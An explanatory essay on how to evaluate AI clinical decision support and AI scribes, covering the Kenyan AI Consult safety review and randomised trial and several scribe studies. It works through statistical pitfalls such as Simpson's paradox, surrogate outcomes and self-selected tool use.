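A tool can lower the average error rate and still introduce errors in some visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked for such visits among 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to use the tool. Kenyan physicians compared each clinician's first notes, the tool's advice and the final notes.

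The tool's advice was judged harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), and at least part of it appeared in the final notes in 67 of these (58%). In 547 consultations, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, and the tool led the clinician to remove or reduce that risk in 118 (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

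The two percentages measure different things, so they do not by themselves show automation bias. A clinician has to change something to benefit from good advice, whereas bad advice may be an approval of a mistake that is already in the notes. A clinician who ignores the screen will then appear to have followed the bad advice. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved an omission of this kind.

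Clinicians' tendency to leave notes unchanged could by itself produce the 58%. For example, 53 of the 115 harmful suggestions could have approved an existing mistake, which then stayed in the notes. If clinicians adopted 22% of the other 62, the same share as for good advice, harmful advice would appear in 53 + 14 = 67 final notes, the number the reviewers counted. The study doesn't include a count of each kind of suggestion. Future reviews should count them separately, because only advice that introduces a new error leaves a patient worse off than they would be without the tool.

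On the raw counts, the tool did more good than harm: it reduced a risk in 118 consultations and added a risk in at most 67. Penda's follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice. However, clinicians used the tool in only 47% of consultations, and they may have chosen unusual ones. One reviewer also raised ten of the 37 major concerns, so the count depends partly on who reviewed which record.

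Some of the tool's mistakes would be hard to predict from a benchmark. Clinicians write "FGC" for "fair general condition", but the model read it as "female genital circumcision". Other errors came from local circumstances. For example, the model treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level.

### Treatment failure in the 2025 trial

Four days after the 11-week comparison ended, a new trial started in the same network. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They used cluster randomisation, with all of a clinician's patients in the same group, because clinicians who had learned from the tool would still have that knowledge when treating patients without it. This design reduces precision,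 and the design effect measures by how much.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

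Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours having no tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Listeners could not tell from that description that treatment had failed for more patients in the AI group.

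### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The most likely explanation is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, whether or not clinicians use AI, the AI group will look worse.

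The paper does not report failures for each clinic, so the next table combines the real enrolment at these two clinics with invented numbers of failures.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16 of 401 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 9 of 585 (1.5%) |
| Both | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) | 25 of 986 (2.5%) |

In this example the tool reduces failures by about a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic avoids it, because the model then mostly compares patients at the same clinic.

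Differences between clinicians could also have contributed. If a few busy clinicians in the AI group had many failures, they would dominate the raw count but get less weight in the statistical model. Publishing the number of failures for each clinic and clinician would show which explanation is right.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for an imbalance that is plain from the enrolment figures. It is still imprecise, with an interval running from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 196 failures averaged only 12 per clinic, and the model pulls the estimate for a clinic with little data towards the average for all clinics.

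The trial randomised clinicians in blocks of four to eight, and the paper mentions no separate blocks for each clinic. Randomising them within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier study, would probably have kept the raw and adjusted results closer together.

The timing of the trial may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Many control clinicians had probably taken part in the earlier study, and some would have used AI Consult until four days before the trial began. In that study, the share of visits where the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its output, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If those in the control group kept these habits after losing the tool, they would have done better than clinicians who had never used it.

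### Better notes as a surrogate outcome

Physicians on the trial's expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times higher with the tool on all three, so the trial would have been a clear success if it had measured only notes.

Note quality is a surrogate here for the health of patients. Surrogates provide more data sooner. Every visit produces a note, while only about one in 50 ends in treatment failure. For a surrogate to be useful, the tool's effect on it has to predict the tool's effect on patients. A correlation between note quality and patient health is not enough. Careful clinicians may write good notes and also have healthier patients, but getting a careless clinician to write better notes may not help their patients.

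For example, AI Consult might flag that the notes contain no information about allergies. One clinician asks the patient, learns of a penicillin allergy and prescribes something else, which improves both the note and the care. Another, writing up the visit after the patient has left for the pharmacy, adds a sentence to clear the warning, which improves only the note. Both cases are realistic because the software let clinicians copy suggestions into the record, and Penda found that some wrote their notes after the patient had moved on.

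The trial also counted some of the things clinicians did, which come between the notes and the patient's recovery.

| Action | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

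None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were too small to reveal a modest improvement. But the upper limit of the confidence interval for correct antibiotic use was an odds ratio of 1.55, below the ratio of about 1.7 for improvement in the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. On these measures, clinicians' notes improved more than their decisions.

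The tool may still have helped patients. In the University of Birmingham's press release, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many illnesses in primary care get better on their own, so even much better decisions may barely change how patients fare. A rough calculation supports this. In Korom and colleagues' study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have made a treatment fail, the trial should have found 3.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Its estimate was five fewer, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Reliably detecting a reduction of 3.6 would take about 43,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering. The trial's results are therefore compatible with the tool either helping patients a little or only improving notes.

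Treatment failure is an imperfect measure of health because it depends partly on whether patients decide to seek more care. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for an antibiotic that Penda's clinician had rightly refused. Counting return visits could therefore make clinicians who prescribe well look worse, so researchers should report clinical deterioration separately from other visits.

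### Trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Other clinicians rely on the note, so a scribe that saves time but leaves out an allergy could be dangerous.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties were randomly assigned to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write their notes as usual. Compared with the control group, physicians using Nabla reduced their writing time per note by 9.5% (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimated reduction with DAX was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

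The evidence that Nabla is the better product is borderline. The two products' estimates differ by about eight percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is also roughly eight points. A hospital could reasonably choose between them on price or privacy.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times per note.

| | Before the trial | During the trial | Change |
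|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 4 min 30 s | 3 min 49 s | −41 s |
| Control group | 4 min 22 s | 4 min 4 s | −18 s |

Physicians who used the Nabla scribe became 41 seconds, or 15%, faster per visit. Physicians with no scribe also became 18 seconds faster, perhaps because they knew that someone was timing them. Without this control group, the researchers would have credited Nabla with the full 41 seconds. The difference of 23 seconds adds up to less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits.

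The saving is small partly because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If it had no effect on the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds each time they used it (23 seconds divided by 0.295). A hospital that persuaded physicians to use it more often might save more time overall, unless the physicians had already chosen the visits it suited best.

Physicians with either scribe also reported less burnout than the control group. The improvement was about the same for both products, although only Nabla clearly saved time. Talking to a patient without typing may be less tiring even if the note takes just as long. But the physicians knew which group they were in, so their expectations could also explain the result.

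A second trial, led from Wisconsin, introduced the scribe in stages. All 66 practitioners began without it and were randomly assigned to one of three waves, which started using it six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the control group. Because everyone eventually got the tool, this design is easier to accept for staff who don't want to miss out. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (10 to 33) and reported less exhaustion. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of days.

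### Scribe studies without randomisation

A much larger study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US hospitals over more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a reduction of 10%, and saw half a patient more per week. Total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so some of the time saved on notes apparently went into other work there.

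The 10% figure is close to UCLA's result for Nabla, which makes it more believable, but nobody assigned these clinicians to use a scribe. The comparison also found that clinicians who used one in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. This may not mean heavier use would help others, because clinicians who save the most time have the best reason to keep using the tool.

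The same problem is greater when clinicians decide at each visit whether to use a tool. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, examined emergency physicians who could switch a scribe on or off for each patient. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, the physicians used the scribe in 11% of 8,740 visits and spent 28% less time on documentation during those visits. But they tended to use it for less urgent patients who needed no interpreter.

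A scribe that saves no time could produce a similar figure. Suppose that simple visits take 2.5 minutes to document and complex ones 4.5, with or without the scribe. If 80% of visits with the scribe are simple, but only 30% of visits without it are, the average times are 2.9 and 3.9 minutes. The scribe then appears to cut documentation time by 26%. Researchers can adjust for urgency if the record contains it, but not for a physician's sense that a conversation will be easy to summarise.

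Moramarco's before-and-after study of consultation summaries avoided this problem by comparing clinicians with themselves. Such studies are cheap because they can use data that a clinic already collects, but they cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. At UCLA, physicians without a scribe became 7% faster during the trial, so ordinary changes could account for most of Moramarco's 9% saving. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, which Reiter cites as another before-and-after study, also found that clinicians spent less time on notes. In their comments, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day and another reported saving far less than expected.

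The review also describes a pilot in one emergency department that compared an AI scribe with human scribes. Physicians treating adults spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The same product, Abridge, saved practitioners time in the Wisconsin trial, so whether it saves physicians time depends on who was writing the notes before.

### Did anyone check the notes for errors?

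| Study | Comparison | Less time on notes | Check on the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 physicians, randomly assigned | 9.5% with Nabla, no clear saving with DAX | Physicians' estimates of how often they saw errors |
| Wisconsin | 66 practitioners, random start dates | 22 minutes a day | Ratings of quality, review of billing codes |
| Five US hospitals | Users and non-users, not randomised | 16 minutes a day | None reported |
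| Moramarco | 20 clinicians, before and after | 9% | Errors in 20 notes of each kind |

Physicians at UCLA said that clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. But physicians can report only the errors they notice, so the errors they miss stay in the record. In Wisconsin, average quality ratings were high, from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across aspects of quality, and billing codes became more accurate. However, a few dangerous omissions would barely lower an average rating.

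Moramarco had people search finished notes for mistakes and found slightly fewer in the edited summaries than in the handwritten notes. But with only 20 notes of each kind, he could easily have missed a large difference. If 5% of handwritten notes and 10% of edited ones contained a serious error, he would have expected one bad handwritten note and two bad edited ones.

A better check would be feasible. Researchers could record a random sample of consultations in both groups, with the patients' consent. A clinician who doesn't know who drafted the notes could then compare each signed note with its recording. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10% would take about 430 notes per group, plus some more to allow for similarities among notes by the same physician. UCLA's physicians saw that many patients in a few days.

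Clinical notes are easier to check when the consultation is prepared, because the researchers know what the note should contain. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 study in which 30 blinded raters compared notes on five standardised cases and preferred those by 18 human writers to those by 11 AI scribes. In practice, a physician is supposed to correct the AI's draft before signing it, so the number of errors left after signing matters more than the quality of the draft.

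### What live trials show and what they miss

In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. A vignette study could have shown that the warnings were good, but probably not that clinicians would leave so much of the advice unused, because its volunteers have set aside time to use the tool, while clinicians at work may have a queue of patients.

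Practical problems also appeared only in the clinics. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, it responded so slowly that its advice came too late, and Penda had to rewrite the software. Some clinicians had already explained the treatment to the patient when a warning appeared, and found it awkward to change the plan.

Reviewing only the warnings a tool gives misses those it should have given. Korom and colleagues' panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours are therefore informative, but clinicians would be unwise to stop checking when they see green. Live trials rarely measure how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes, because researchers cannot plant errors in real care and usually have no set of correct answers for real patients.

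Rare harms are also hard to measure in these trials. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most such events or nearly doubled them.

The trials were also short. The Kenyan team followed each patient for 14 days, too short a time to see the consequences of missing high blood pressure. UCLA's trial lasted two months and Wisconsin's 24 weeks. A physician who reads every draft carefully in the first month may only skim them after a year of mostly good ones. Clinicians' skills could also decline with long use, or improve, as the falling number of first red warnings at Penda suggests. A hospital could check for these changes by continuing to audit random notes after the trial and by occasionally having clinicians work through prepared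 cases without the tool.

### What unrandomised records add

Ordinary records can cover far more patients than a trial, and for much longer. If a tool seriously injured one patient in 20,000, probably none of the 4,693 patients in the Kenyan trial's AI group would have been injured by it. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could expect around 20 such injuries a year if clinicians used the tool at every visit. Staff who report and investigate injuries might then notice a pattern.

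Some records have no natural comparison because the system does something nobody did before. Reiter's example is software that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. Its developers classified 3,500 alerts and found that 23% contained new information. From this kind of observational study, a bank can learn how many alerts its staff would have to read to find a useful one, but not whether the alerts improve lending decisions.

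Individual incidents are harder to interpret. During Korom and colleagues' study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the control group. The tool had raised several red warnings about the heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician was in the AI group. This was early in the study, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. The researchers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

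The hidden warnings were at least relevant, and showing them might have saved the patients who died. But the warnings alone are weak evidence of this, because about 40% of visits in the control group ended with an unresolved red warning and nearly all of those patients survived. Penda could learn more by having physicians review a random sample of similar hidden warnings and count how many patients needed urgent care. This would show how many false alarms clinicians would have to investigate for each patient in real danger.
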